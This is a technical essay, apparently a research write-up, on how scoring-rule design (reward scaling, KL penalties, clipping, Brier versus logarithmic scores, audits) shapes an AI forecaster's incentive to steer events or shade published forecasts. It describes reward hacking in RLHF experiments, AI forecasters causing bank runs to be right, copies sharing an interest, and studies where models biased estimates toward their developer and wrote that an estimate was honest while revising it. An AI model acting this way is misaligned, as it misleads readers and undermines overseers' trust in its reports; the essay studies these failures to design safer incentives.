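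A developer might want to shrink rewards only for questions where steering is a serious danger, such as those about bank runs. GRPO cancels this too, because all the answers to one question share the same multiplier. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports this cancellation for a method that scales right-or-wrong rewards differently from prompt to prompt. The intended scaling survives if developers subtract the group average but don't divide by the standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that this division also gives extra weight to prompts where the rewards barely differ, and reports better results without it when rewards are noisy.

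Scaling down the forecasting score can also still have an effect when it is one of several rewards. If developers add the rewards together before normalising, a smaller forecasting reward has less weight relative to the rest. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proposes normalising each reward separately so that one with a large spread doesn't dominate the others. That would undo any attempt to keep the forecasting reward small.

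### A penalty for leaving the reference model

Developers often start from a model that already behaves acceptably, called the reference model, and penalise the new model for departing from it. The usual penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently the two models distribute their answers. Because this penalty is separate from the score, it doesn't shrink when the reward does. Shrinking the reward therefore keeps the new model closer to the reference model, unless the training method normalises the reward first.

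Without normalisation, the best model under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability in the reference model) × exp(reward ÷ β).

If the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by R, the exponential factor for one answer is at most exp(R/β) times the average factor, so training can make any answer at most exp(R/β) times as likely as it was in the reference model. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000-fold, and cutting the rewards to a tenth lowers it to 2.7-fold. Many practical settings would make the limit far too loose to help. Vojnovic and Yun mention 0.04 as the default β for GRPO in a popular training library. With unnormalised rewards from 0 to 1, that value would permit a 72-billion-fold increase.

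The same limit applies to good forecasting. If the reference model uses an excellent research method in one of every thousand answers, a 2.7-fold limit keeps it below 0.3% of answers. Shrinking the reward can favour research only if the reference model already does research fairly often and rarely steers.

Suppose the three options have the same expected Brier rewards as before (0.75, 0.84 and 0.9525) but no dollar costs. Suppose also that the reference model does research in 10% of its answers, steers in one answer per million and otherwise does nothing.

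| β | Research after training | Steering after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | 0.0007% |
| 0.02 | 91% | 0.25% |
| 0.01 | 57% | 43% |

The rarity of steering in the reference model now discourages it, as the $1,000 cost did. With a β of 0.02, the model can learn to do research but can't learn much steering. Multiplying the reward by five at the same β would have the same effect as cutting β to 0.004, and the model would then steer in almost every answer. If the reference model already steered as often as it did research, steering would be more common than research after training at every value of β. The reference model could easily steer that often when steering only takes an exaggerated number, since an ordinary language model may exaggerate numbers without intending to influence anyone.

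The limit is weaker for an AI agent that acts in several steps. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, explains that the argument holds if each action has a fixed result but fails if results depend on chance. After bad luck, the agent may depart from the reference model again to pursue a reward it missed, and these departures can add up to more than the reward range would allow in a single step. Liu proves a looser limit that involves a power of the probability. If the power is two, and ignoring a constant factor, something that happens once in a thousand attempts after training could have been as rare as once in a million before.

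Developers may also replace the reference model during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeatedly replacing it with the latest version of the model being trained. The paper proves that with a fixed reference model, a basic training method can take exponentially many steps to find the best answers, even when the starting model produces those answers often. Regular replacement avoids this because each round needs only a small improvement. But the limit then applies to each round separately, so the allowed increases multiply. If R/β is 1, each round allows a 2.7-fold increase, and twenty rounds allow a 485-million-fold increase. A developer who wants the most capable forecaster therefore has a good reason to keep replacing the reference model, even though doing so removes the limit that would have kept steering rare.

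### Experiments with bounded rewards

Researchers have also tested reward limits against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the formula or judge that rewards it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, used PPO to train a small language model to score well with a reward model, a second AI trained to imitate human preferences. A third AI then compared the language model's answers from before and after this training. A win rate of 50% would mean the answers were no better or worse overall. The rates below correct for the third AI's tendency to favor longer answers.

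| Reward during training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
| Rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| S-shaped curve that levels off at 1 | 70.8% |

With the unlimited reward, the model learned to write long, often meaningless answers that the reward model scored highly. Clipping the reward didn't help. One likely reason is that the clipping range moved up with the average reward, so the model could keep increasing its reward by making its answers worse. Fu and colleagues also tried fixed ceilings, and lower ceilings reduced this reward hacking.

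The S-shaped curve compares each answer's reward with the reward for the starting model's answers. It rises steeply at first and flattens as the new answers' advantage grows. It kept working through a second pass over the training data, while the rescaled reward began to fail. The benefit was smaller with GRPO. For Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model, the win rate with an unshaped reward fell from about 68% to 52% during training, while the run with the S-shaped curve ended near 62%. For Qwen3 4B, which showed no sustained hacking, the unshaped reward did slightly better, at 84% against 81%.

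These results support limiting a reward when its highest values are the least trustworthy. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's preferences stopped matching the judge's above about 80%. A forecasting score doesn't have this weakness, because it depends on what happened. An AI that correctly forecasts a bank run at 100% earns a Brier reward of 1 whether it foresaw the run or caused it. Flattening the top of the reward lowers the reward in both cases, so the success of the S-shaped curve against reward hacking doesn't show that the curve would stop an AI from steering events.

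### One act, many questions

A cap per question may not deter steering if one act affects many questions. A run on a large bank would help to settle questions about its share price, its chief executive's job, the regulator's response and deposits at rival banks. Suppose b is $1,000 for each question and steering costs $1,000 in total. Raising the chance of the forecast event to 95% on one question gains only $202.50, so steering isn't worthwhile. If the same act does this on five questions, it gains $1,012.50, which is more than it costs.

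Research still earns more at that point if $9 buys the same improvement on each question as before. With nine questions, steering earns more, $7,572.50 against $7,479, but lowering the reward would restore the incentive for research. Once there are 50 questions, no value of b makes research the best option, because steering costs only $20 per question and would need to cost $20.25.

Capping the reward may not work when an AI forecaster has many copies. Suppose a thousand newspapers each use a copy of the same forecaster and cap its reward at a thousandth of the usual amount. If each copy cares only about its own reward, the cap may work, because the copy that does the work of steering events gets only a thousandth of the benefit. If the copies all care about their combined reward, one copy has as much reason to steer events as a single forecaster with the full reward. The copies don't have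 to communicate, since each can work out that the others would benefit.

Training can create such a shared interest without anyone intending it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied a related danger, in which a learning system changes the data it will later receive. For example, a recommender might gradually change its users' tastes. A system trained only on its immediate reward may have no incentive to exploit this. But developers sometimes add an outer loop that adjusts the learning process to improve results over time, and this can favour systems that have made their own future data easier. The researchers built simple tests for the problem, and some of the learning methods they tried failed. The same methods passed when the researchers moved systems between environments, so that a system rarely benefited from the changes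 it had made.

Shrinking the reward doesn't remove the link between steering events and earning more reward. An outer training loop that keeps the best-performing forecasters would choose the same ones if every reward were a thousand times smaller. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al., 2021) presents a causal framework for analysing when an agent has an incentive to change its environment.

A cap on the total reward would close the gap left by per-question caps, but only if it covered every question that one act could affect and every copy of the forecaster that shared the benefit. Developers would have to decide which questions to group together, and a forecaster looking for a way to steer events might know of connections they had missed. Financial regulators face a similar task when they add up a trader's positions across different accounts.

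The total must also leave enough money for honest work. In the example, each question needs a b of at least $100 to pay for research. If a single $1,000 act could move all the questions, the newspaper could safely pay for research on at most 49 of them. It would also have to share out the total in advance, because if it paid the full rate until the money ran out, the forecaster would have no reason to be accurate afterwards.

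### A fixed fee and an audit

If a developer keeps shrinking the reward, the honest-score curve becomes flat, and the forecaster gains nothing from steering events or from being accurate. Chan uses audits to restore the incentive for accuracy. The forecaster receives a fixed fee and faces an expected penalty that grows with the distance between its forecast and the event's underlying chance, so it does best by reporting that chance exactly.

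Audits also make it possible for a smaller score to improve the forecast. In the drift example, suppose the expected audit penalty is c times the squared distance from the underlying 70%. If the newspaper multiplies the Brier reward by b, Chan's formula gives a best forecast of

0.7 + 0.1 ÷ (1 + 2c/b).

Without audits, c is zero and the best forecast is 80% for every b. With c = 1 and the full Brier reward, the best forecast is 73.3%. Cutting the reward to a tenth lowers it to 70.5%, as would making the audit penalty ten times larger instead. As b approaches zero, the best forecast approaches 70%, which is the fixed-fee case. Under a fixed fee, only the audit penalty depends on the forecast, so in theory even a very small penalty is enough to make 70% the best forecast.

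In practice, the audit has to replace the scoring rule as the forecaster's incentive to be accurate. Chan points out that an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible to an auditor as the right one. The model also assumes that the forecaster already knows the underlying chance, so it doesn't cover how to pay for the research needed to find it. For a human expert, the fee can be a salary and the penalty can follow from an investigation. Chan doubts that this carries over to algorithms, because it is unclear how anyone would impose the penalty on one. Developers could subtract a penalty from the reward during training, but they would need to estimate how likely the event would have been without the AI's influence. If they got that estimate from another forecaster, they would be training the AI to agree with that forecaster even when it was wrong.

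## Clipping and reshaping the scoring rule

Clipping, unlike dividing the reward by a thousand, changes the shape of the honest-score curve. It cuts off the extremes, where the stake under the logarithmic score is unlimited. "Clipping" can mean two operations that look similar in code but have different effects. A developer can clip the forecast, replacing any extreme probability with the nearest permitted one before scoring it, which leaves honesty among the best strategies. Or the developer can score the forecast as stated but set a minimum score, which rewards forecasters for overstating their certainty.

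### Clipped forecasts and floored scores

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 2% chance and earns the logarithmic score. The newspaper wants no score to be worse than −ln 100, or −4.61, which is the score for giving 1% to something that then happens. It can treat every forecast below 1% as 1% and every forecast above 99% as 99%. Or it can leave the forecasts unchanged and raise any score below −4.61 to that level. The forecaster's expected scores are as follows.

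| Stated chance | Forecast clipped to 1–99% | Score floored at −4.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.098 | −0.098 |
| 1% | −0.102 | −0.102 |
| 0% | −0.102 | −0.092 |

With the floor, the forecaster does better by saying 0% than by reporting its true estimate, because a forecast of 0% loses only 4.61 if the event happens and earns a perfect score of zero if it doesn't. Clipping the forecast removes that perfect score, because the newspaper treats 0% as 1% and the forecaster loses 0.01 even if the event doesn't happen.

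The floor also distorts some forecasts above 1%. A forecaster gains by reporting 0% whenever it believes the chance is below about 2.7%, and by reporting 100% whenever it believes the chance is above about 97.3%. For any low floor, the lower cut-off is roughly e (2.718) times the probability at which the floor takes effect.

A general result explains why clipping the forecast is safer. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) prove in *Properization* that a scoring rule becomes proper if the scorer replaces each stated belief with the permitted report that is best for someone who holds that belief. If permitted reports run from 1% to 99%, the best one for a forecaster who believes 0.3% is 1%, which is what clipping substitutes. The forecaster therefore loses nothing by saying 0.3%, but it would get the same score by saying 0% or 1%, so the clipped rule is proper but no longer strictly proper.

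Brehmer and Gneiting's construction can also discard much of the detail in a forecast. Under the absolute-error reward, 1 − |y − p|, a forecaster who believes 20% does best by reporting 0%. The construction replaces each reported probability with the best report for a forecaster who believes it, which turns this reward into the zero–one score. That score is proper, but it depends only on whether the forecast was on the right side of 50%, so it gives a forecaster no reason to distinguish 51% from 99%.

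Forecasting projects use both operations. Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, which has the same effect as clipping the forecast. On questions about a quantity, Metaculus adds a small uniform amount to every forecast distribution to prevent extreme logarithmic scores. Forecasters who know this can subtract the amount in advance, so the addition mainly affects outcomes they consider very unlikely.

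FluSight, an influenza forecasting contest, instead cut off logarithmic scores at −10. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* notes that this makes the score improper. The effect was probably small, because a floor that low rewards forecasters for rounding a probability down to zero only when it is below about 0.012%. The minimum probability that Ye and colleagues use with the logarithmic score also makes it improper, but their main experiments use the Brier reward, which needs no floor.

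### What clipping does to steering

Clipping the forecast barely reduces what a forecaster can gain by influencing the event before forecasting. Turning a coin flip into a certainty gains the forecaster 0.683 when forecasts are limited to 1–99%, compared with 0.693 without the limit. Clipping reduces the largest stake a forecaster can have in the outcome after committing to a forecast much more.

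| Permitted forecasts | Gain from fixing a coin flip before forecasting | Largest stake after forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100% | 0.693 | unlimited |
| 0.1–99.9% | 0.692 | 6.9 |
| 1–99% | 0.683 | 4.6 |
| 5–95% | 0.642 | 2.9 |
| 10–90% | 0.588 | 2.2 |
| 25–75% | 0.405 | 1.1 |

The middle column changes slowly because clipping only straightens the ends of the honest-score curve. Above 99%, the curve continues as a straight line with a slope of 4.6. A forecaster gains nothing by saying 100% instead of 99%, but still gains 0.046 by raising the event's actual chance from 99% to 100%. Tighter limits reduce the gain from rigging a coin flip, but also reduce the gain from finding out its result by the same amount.

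The right-hand column applies to the engineer who forecasts an on-time launch, then discovers a fault that would certainly delay it. After a forecast of 99.99%, hiding the fault gains 9.2 points under the ordinary logarithmic score, or 4.6 if the rule clips the forecast to 99%. Clipping at 99% would have changed nothing if the engineer had originally forecast 99%, so it helps only with the most confident forecasts. Even then, 4.6 points is nearly seven times what the engineer could gain by finding out the result of a coin flip.

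When a contest rewards improvement over an earlier forecast, clipping also limits the gain from causing an event, but it can increase that gain relative to the gain from investigating. Suppose the earlier forecast gave an event a 0.1% chance and the forecaster agrees. Causing the event earns 6.9 points without clipping and 4.6 with forecasts limited to 1–99%. The expected gain from finding out whether the event will happen falls by a larger proportion, from 0.0079 to 0.0046. Causing the event therefore earns about 870 times as much as investigating it without clipping, and 1,000 times as much with clipping.

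The effect of clipping a published forecast depends on whether the newspaper prints the clipped number or the original. In the bank example, the AI did best under the Brier reward by announcing a run at 100%, which made the actual chance 94.6%. If the newspaper clips forecasts to 5–95% and prints the result, the AI's best forecast is 95%, and the chance of a run falls only to 92.8%. If the newspaper prints the original number and clips it only for scoring, the AI still announces 100%. Its expected reward rises slightly, from 0.946 to 0.949, because the score is based on 95%, which is closer to the true chance than 100%.

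The same mistake makes forecasts of rare events worse. In Chan's drift model, with an underlying chance of 1% and an influence of 0.25, the best forecast under the logarithmic score is 0.35%. If the newspaper clips the forecast at 1% for scoring but prints the unclipped number, the best forecast becomes 0%, because the score no longer penalizes understating the chance.

### The Brier score as a bounded alternative

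A developer who wants a limited stake can switch to the Brier score, which remains strictly proper and never has a stake above 1. Because the two scores use different units, the table below shows each stake divided by the score gained under the same rule from learning the result of a coin flip.

| Rule | Stake after a 99% forecast | Stake after a 99.99% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 6.6 | 13.3 |
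| Logarithmic, forecasts clipped to 1–99% | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Brier | 3.9 | 4.0 |

By this measure, a developer would have to clip the logarithmic score at about 8% and 92% to reduce its largest stake to that of the Brier score. The clipped score would not reward a forecaster for distinguishing a 1% chance from a 7% chance, but the Brier score would. The Brier score is therefore the better way to limit the stake of a forecaster that might tamper with an event after forecasting it.

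The ranking reverses when the danger comes from the published number itself. With an influence of 0.25 in the drift model, the forecast that maximises the expected Brier reward is 0% for every event with an underlying chance below one in six. If the underlying chance is 10%, the forecaster announces 0% under the Brier reward, and the actual chance is 7.5%. Under the logarithmic score it announces about 5.2%, and the actual chance is 8.8%. Both forecasts are too low, but only the Brier forecast implies that readers can ignore the risk entirely. Oesterheld and colleagues find the same pattern in their simulations, and they consider it an advantage of the logarithmic score that its errors stay limited when measured in odds.

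The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores seems to make little difference to ordinary accuracy. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same language model with five different proper rules on 7,076 questions about past events, then tested it on 965 others. They clipped all forecasts to 0.1–99.9%. The model trained with the Brier score had an average squared error of 0.1648, compared with 0.1653 for the one trained with the logarithmic score and 0.1861 before training. The model trained with the logarithmic score was better calibrated. Its stated probabilities differed from observed frequencies by 4.3 percentage points on average, compared with 5.7 for the Brier-trained model. The main comparison uses one training run per rule, so differences this small may not appear again in repeated runs.

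Putting the reward in the wrong part of the probability range does more harm. Any limit on the stake also limits the total curvature of the honest-score curve, because the curve's slope equals the stake and can rise only from the lowest permitted stake to the highest. The Brier score spreads this curvature evenly. Beta(8,8), another rule that Turtel and colleagues tested, concentrates it near 50% and leaves the curve almost straight towards 0% and 100%. The model trained with Beta(8,8) had a calibration gap of 9.5 points, not much better than the 11.0 points before training.

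### Rare and severe events

Clipping does the most harm when an unlikely event would cause a very large loss. Suppose engineers think a dam's chance of failing this year is either 1% or 0.01%, with equal probability, and that a failure would cost $10 billion. The expected loss is $100 million in one case and $1 million in the other, so the owner would pay a lot to know which is right. But if forecasts are clipped at a minimum of 1%, the forecaster earns nothing extra for finding out, because a forecast of 0.01% is scored as 1%.

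The ordinary logarithmic score gives a reward of 0.0032 for settling the matter, about 0.5% of its reward for finding out the result of a coin flip. The Brier score gives 0.000025, about 0.01% of its coin-flip reward, so switching to Brier leaves only a very small incentive to study rare events. More data can't fix a clipped score. If a thousand dams each have a 0.9% chance of failing, a forecaster who gives each one 0.001% will score exactly as well as one who gives the right figure, even after about nine of the dams have failed. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem in their training, where clipping at 0.1% weakens the penalty for overconfidence about unlikely events.

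Widening the range of permitted forecasts restores the distinction, but the largest stake rises by about 2.3 points each time the developer makes the lowest permitted forecast ten times smaller. Allowing forecasts down to 0.01% would let the dam forecaster earn the full 0.0032 and would raise the largest stake from 4.6 to 9.2. That increase may be acceptable if the forecaster can't affect the dam, but the small gain doesn't justify it if the forecaster also controls the floodgates.

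### Shaping the rule to keep published forecasts honest

Clipping and the Brier score both limit the stake, but neither stops a forecaster from exaggerating to influence its audience. On yes-or-no questions, a differently shaped honest-score curve can reduce the exaggeration. The error in the best published forecast is at most the influence times the ratio of the curve's slope to its curvature. To keep this error small at every probability, the curvature must be large compared with the slope. Curvature is the rate at which the slope grows, so the slope must grow in proportion to its own size, which is exponential growth.

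Oesterheld and colleagues therefore use an honest-score curve whose slope is proportional to exp(Kp). The slope divided by the curvature is then 1/K at every forecast p, so the error is at most the influence divided by K. In the drift example with an underlying chance of 70% and an influence of 0.25, setting K to 10 gives a best forecast of 73.3% for an event that happens 70.8% of the time. The error is 2.5 percentage points, compared with 7.5 under the Brier reward. More generally, they prove in Theorem 5 that for two outcomes, any limit on the influence and any ε above zero, some proper rule keeps the error below ε. If the influence is below 1, a rule can also keep the forecast within ε of the fixed point.

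The price is that stakes differ enormously between probabilities. With an influence of 0.5, the formula in the paper makes stakes near 2/3 about 3 times those near 1/2 for ε = 0.05, and about 360 times for ε = 0.01. Even these figures are too low. The value of K in the published proof guarantees an error of only 2ε by the paper's own bound, and correcting it squares the ratios, to about 11 and 130,000. (Oesterheld and colleagues measure error across both outcomes together, so ε = 0.05 means 3.5 percentage points.)

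Suppose a newspaper sets K to 10 and limits the largest stake, at a forecast of 100%, to $1,000. The stake is then $6.74 at a forecast of 50% and less than 5 cents at 0%. A forecaster would have very little reason to study an event unless it was nearly certain to happen. Oesterheld and colleagues expect the same of AI models, which might learn to forecast well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2.

No choice of curve can avoid such differences if the error must be very small. Theorem 6 bounds the ratio between the largest and smallest penalties for a misstatement of a small fixed size, over a range of probabilities. For any proper rule that keeps the error below ε, this ratio grows exponentially as ε shrinks, even if the range excludes forecasts near 0% and 100%. With an influence of 0.5 and forecasts between 25% and 75%, the ratio must be at least 650 million for ε = 0.001. For ε = 0.01, the formula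 gives a lower bound below 1, which every rule satisfies. The theorem therefore does not exclude moderately honest rules with tolerable stakes.

Limiting how much the stakes may vary therefore limits how honest published forecasts can be. Suppose the newspaper uses an exponential rule for forecasts between 25% and 75%, and the influence is 0.25. If stakes may differ by a factor of 10 over that range, the error is 5.4 percentage points. A factor of 100 reduces it to 2.7 points and a factor of 10,000 to 1.4, so halving the error requires squaring the permitted variation. A symmetric curve that steepens in both directions from 50% needs only about the square root as much variation in its penalties, but the variation it needs still grows exponentially as the error shrinks.

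Honest forecasts may not help the bank, either. The exponential rule gives a higher score when the event is more likely, so it rewards the forecaster for choosing the highest fixed point. With K set to 50, the AI's highest-scoring forecast in the bank example is 92.7% and the chance of a run is 91.6%, so the forecast is nearly accurate but the bank will probably fail. Reversing the curve, so that the score is higher when the event is less likely, lowers the forecast to 8.9% and the chance of a run to 9.6%. But the newspaper then has to know in advance which outcome is bad, as it does with the deduction for runs.

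The one-sided reward is a more serious problem if the forecaster can act before forecasting, because the rule then makes one kind of steering more profitable, even though it was designed to stop another. With K at 10 and the $1,000 limit, finding out the result of a coin flip is worth about $49, while causing the event is worth about $99. Under the Brier score, the two are worth the same.

### Three or more outcomes

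Even the exponential rule fails when an election has three candidates. Oesterheld and colleagues prove (Theorem 7) that with three outcomes and a given limit on the influence, no choice of proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, because the forecaster can now misstate the chances in more than one direction. For example, it could exaggerate one trailing candidate's chances at the expense of the other's. If this drives voters towards the front-runner, the result becomes more predictable and the forecaster's expected score rises.

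The honest-score curve for three outcomes is a bowl-shaped surface above a triangle, where each point of the triangle is one set of chances. Honest forecasts on the same contour line of the bowl earn the same expected score. A designer can make the bowl steeper across the contours, much as the exponential rule steepens the curve for two outcomes, where there are no contours to move along. But with three outcomes, a forecast can also move along a contour, and the penalty for that, relative to the bowl's steepness, depends on how tightly the contour bends. A contour that encloses a large part of the triangle can't bend tightly everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues find a nearly straight stretch of such a contour and construct an audience whose reaction makes it worthwhile to move the forecast along it.

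Splitting the election into three yes-or-no questions doesn't help if one forecaster answers all three and its probabilities have to add up to 100%. The sum of proper scores for the three answers is also a proper scoring rule for the whole election, so Theorem 7 still applies.

When the influence is small, the theorem establishes an unavoidable error of only about 0.013 times the influence, using the same combined measure as before. For three outcomes, the Brier score guarantees an error of at most 0.82 times the influence, so the best possible guarantee lies between those figures. A better rule might remove most of the error, but not all of it.

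Boeken and colleagues prove a broader impossibility result for classical scoring rules when forecasts affect outcomes. In one of their solutions, the scorer estimates the distance between a forecast p and the event's probability under that forecast, and makes that distance the whole penalty instead of scoring p against a single outcome. For a yes-or-no event, two independent outcomes under the same forecast, y₁ and y₂, are enough. The penalty (p − y₁)(p − y₂) has an expected value equal to the square of that distance.

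Suppose the forecast is 70% and the true chance is also 70%. The penalty is 0.09 if the event happens both times, −0.21 if it happens once and 0.49 if it never happens, so the expected penalty is zero. An accurate forecast of 50% or 99% also has an expected penalty of zero, so the forecaster gains nothing by making the event more predictable. The forecaster still has a reason to learn the true chance, because a wrong forecast has a positive expected penalty.

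This works only where the scorer can observe the same situation twice, as when one published risk estimate applies to two similar groups of patients who don't influence each other. It doesn't work for a particular bank panic, which happens only once. A forecaster that has already published a wrong number can also reduce its penalty by changing the event's probability to match it.

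## Why small stakes fail when the forecaster cares about the outcome

A forecaster that cares only about its score ranks its options the same way however small the score becomes. If it also cares what happens to the bank or what its readers decide, shrinking the score can change that ranking. Suppose the newspaper's AI favors a rival bank and wants the first bank's depositors to worry. Overstating the chance of a run lowers the AI's score but gets it something else it values. This falls outside the definition of steering because the AI isn't trying to earn a better score, but the depositors may still panic.

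### How far the forecaster shades

Let the forecaster overstate the chance by δ, and let the outside benefit be u times δ. Under the Brier reward multiplied by b, the misstatement costs bδ² in expected score. The forecaster's net gain is

uδ − bδ²,

which is largest at

δ = u/(2b).

With u = 10, this gives the following.

| b | Best overstatement | Outside benefit | Score lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
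| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The multiplier b no longer cancels, because it applies to the score but not to the outside benefit. A forecaster who believes the probability is 20% announces 25% when b is 100 and 70% when b is 10. No finite b eliminates the exaggeration, since the penalty for a very small exaggeration is close to zero.

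A reader who knew both u and b could recover the forecaster's belief by subtracting the shading. At b = 100, this works for any belief up to 95%. But a small stake can destroy information as well as bias the forecast. At b = 10, every belief above 50% produces a forecast of 100%, so the reader can't tell a belief of 60% from one of 90%.

For rare events, the logarithmic score distorts the forecast less than the Brier score does. If an event has a 1% chance, u is 10 and b is 100, the forecaster does best under the Brier reward by reporting 6%. Under a logarithmic score scaled to give the same reward for learning the result of a coin flip, it does best by reporting about 1.4%.

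### Offsetting a known interest

Readers often use a forecast to make a yes-or-no decision, so a forecaster who benefits from one of the choices gets the whole benefit at once. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park or, if rain looks likely enough, in a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback.

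Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is 40% or more, the kickback is $20, and the forecaster earns $1,000 times the Brier reward. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% loses $10 in expected reward by saying 40% but gains the $20 kickback, so it says 40% and the mayor rents the hall. Lying pays whenever the forecaster's belief is below the cutoff by less than √(20/1,000), or about 14 points. If the mayor cuts the multiplier to $100, even a forecaster who is certain that it won't rain will say 40%, because the lie costs only $16.

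The remedy is to pay the score and deduct $20 whenever the mayor rents the hall. The forecaster then gains nothing by changing the decision, so honesty is optimal with any positive multiplier. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal has this form, a proper score minus the forecaster's interest in the decision taken. The mayor doesn't have to reveal the cutoff in advance, only promise that the deduction will match whatever decision follows. A human forecaster might refuse a contract whose deductions could exceed the score, but adding a flat fee would solve that problem.

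The deduction has to match the forecaster's interest, which the mayor may know only roughly. Suppose the mayor knows what each decision is worth to the forecaster only to within a $10 range, and deducts the midpoint. Boutilier's bounds then limit the gain from misreporting to $10 and the size of the misreport to √(10/b). That is 10 points when b is $1,000 and 32 points when b is $100. When b is $10, the limit is 100 points, which rules out no misreport. Shrinking the score therefore weakens this remedy too, unless the range of uncertainty about the interest shrinks in proportion.

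The mayor's loss is usually smaller than these errors suggest. A misreport does harm only if it changes the decision, and near the cutoff the two venues are almost equally good. Boutilier recommends bending the honest-score curve most sharply around the cutoffs where a wrong decision does the most harm. This suits a capped score quite well, because a cap on the stake limits the curve's total curvature, and a mayor who only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 40% can put most of that curvature near 40%.

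### A trader with an outside incentive

In a market, other traders can correct for a trader's known interest in the outcome. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, studies two traders, Alice and Bob, who each hold private evidence about an event. Alice moves the price first and Bob second, and each earns the amount by which their move improves the price's logarithmic score. Alice also gets an outside payoff that rises with the final price, as a vaccine maker would if a health agency ordered more vaccine when the market forecast more flu.

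In one example, Alice's honest price is 64% if her evidence is strong and 54% if it is weak. With weak evidence, posting 64% lowers her expected score by 0.021 but gains her 0.1 outside the market if Bob believes her, so she does better by misreporting. Multiplying the score by about 4.8 would restore honest trading.

Bob may still learn what Alice knows, because she can exaggerate at the expense of her own expected score. When her evidence is strong, she posts a price so high that the loss in score wouldn't be worthwhile if her evidence were weak. In the example, the conditions for this put the price at about 75%. Bob infers from it that her evidence is strong, so the final price is correct even though Alice's was not. If the organiser cuts the score to a tenth, Alice has to post about 97% to show the same thing.

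Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of equilibrium exists exactly when the highest price Alice would post with strong evidence is at least as high as the highest she would post with weak evidence. This condition always holds if the two traders' evidence is independent. But the same market can have other equilibria in which Alice sometimes or always posts the same price whether her evidence is strong or weak, so Bob can't recover what she knew.

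The result depends on Bob knowing that Alice has the outside payoff. If she has it only with some probability, an Alice with the payoff and weak evidence can post 64% and pass for an Alice with strong evidence and no payoff. If the payoff is large enough relative to the score, no equilibrium reveals everything. In the example, this happens whenever the multiplier is below about 4.8.

Chen and colleagues also describe a laboratory market that stayed accurate even though half the participants earned extra money when prices rose. Those participants tried to raise prices, and nobody knew which traders they were, but the others accepted trades at lower prices. A newspaper that relies on one AI forecaster has no opposing traders to correct its forecasts.

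### Do current AI systems have such interests?

The most direct evidence comes from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a language model's answers favor the company that made it. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asks for the chance that the "AI bubble" will pop within five years. In another, the user quotes a tweet criticising language models and asks for the chance that any company will reach artificial general intelligence with them. The researchers varied only which of six companies the user mentioned or the tweet tagged.

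Claude models gave more favorable probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer. In the tweet test, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave higher probabilities when the tweet tagged Anthropic, GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave lower probabilities when the tweet tagged Google. The investment result could have an innocent explanation, since a model might reasonably discuss the company the user named. That explanation doesn't work for the tweet question, which asks about any company.

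These effects are small, but the same models shaded their estimates much more when a moral outcome depended on the answer. Betley and colleagues asked for estimates of odd quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user promised a donation to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would land on each side half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed on the good side about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. Claude often wrote in its reasoning that the estimate was honest while revising it until it crossed the threshold.

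These tests offered no reward for accuracy, so they show that outside preferences can affect answers but not how much a larger score would help. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a score, though the experimenters assigned the outside interest. Six AI agents reported how confident they were in their search results, and a coordinator selected the two most confident. Telling the agents that selection would benefit them raised their stated confidence by 22 percentage points, and 96% of the agents that should have missed the cutoff crossed it. Adding a Brier score reduced the inflation to 7 points, but 52% still crossed the cutoff.

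Zhou and colleagues then gave the agents a tool that listed the expected payoff of every possible report. With the Brier score alone, 75% crossed the cutoff, so better arithmetic seems to have made the problem worse. When they also deducted the benefit of selection, as Boutilier proposes, 2% crossed it, and the average misreport fell from 33 points to less than 1. But the deduction had to be accurate. In simulations where software chose each agent's best report, a 5% error in the assumed benefit meant that only about 15% of selections matched those under honest reporting. With a version that also penalized agents for displacing better candidates, 46.5% matched.

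Current models may shade their reports less than their incentives justify because they can't always work out which report is most profitable. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that models chose the most profitable report almost every time when a table showed the payoffs, and much less often when they had only a description of the rules. *The Confidence Game* (2026) reports that a model made mistakes in choosing what confidence to signal because it predicted the user's decision poorly. Both weaknesses could disappear as models improve.

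Testing u/(2b) would require varying the size of a forecasting score for a model that has its own preference about the outcome, and none of these experiments does that.

### The overseer's dilemma

An overseer, meaning whoever sets the AI's reward, has conflicting reasons to lower and raise the stake, b. A low b makes steering not worthwhile for an AI that wants only its score, provided steering takes substantial resources. But if the AI has an outside interest in the outcome, a high b limits how much it shades its forecasts.

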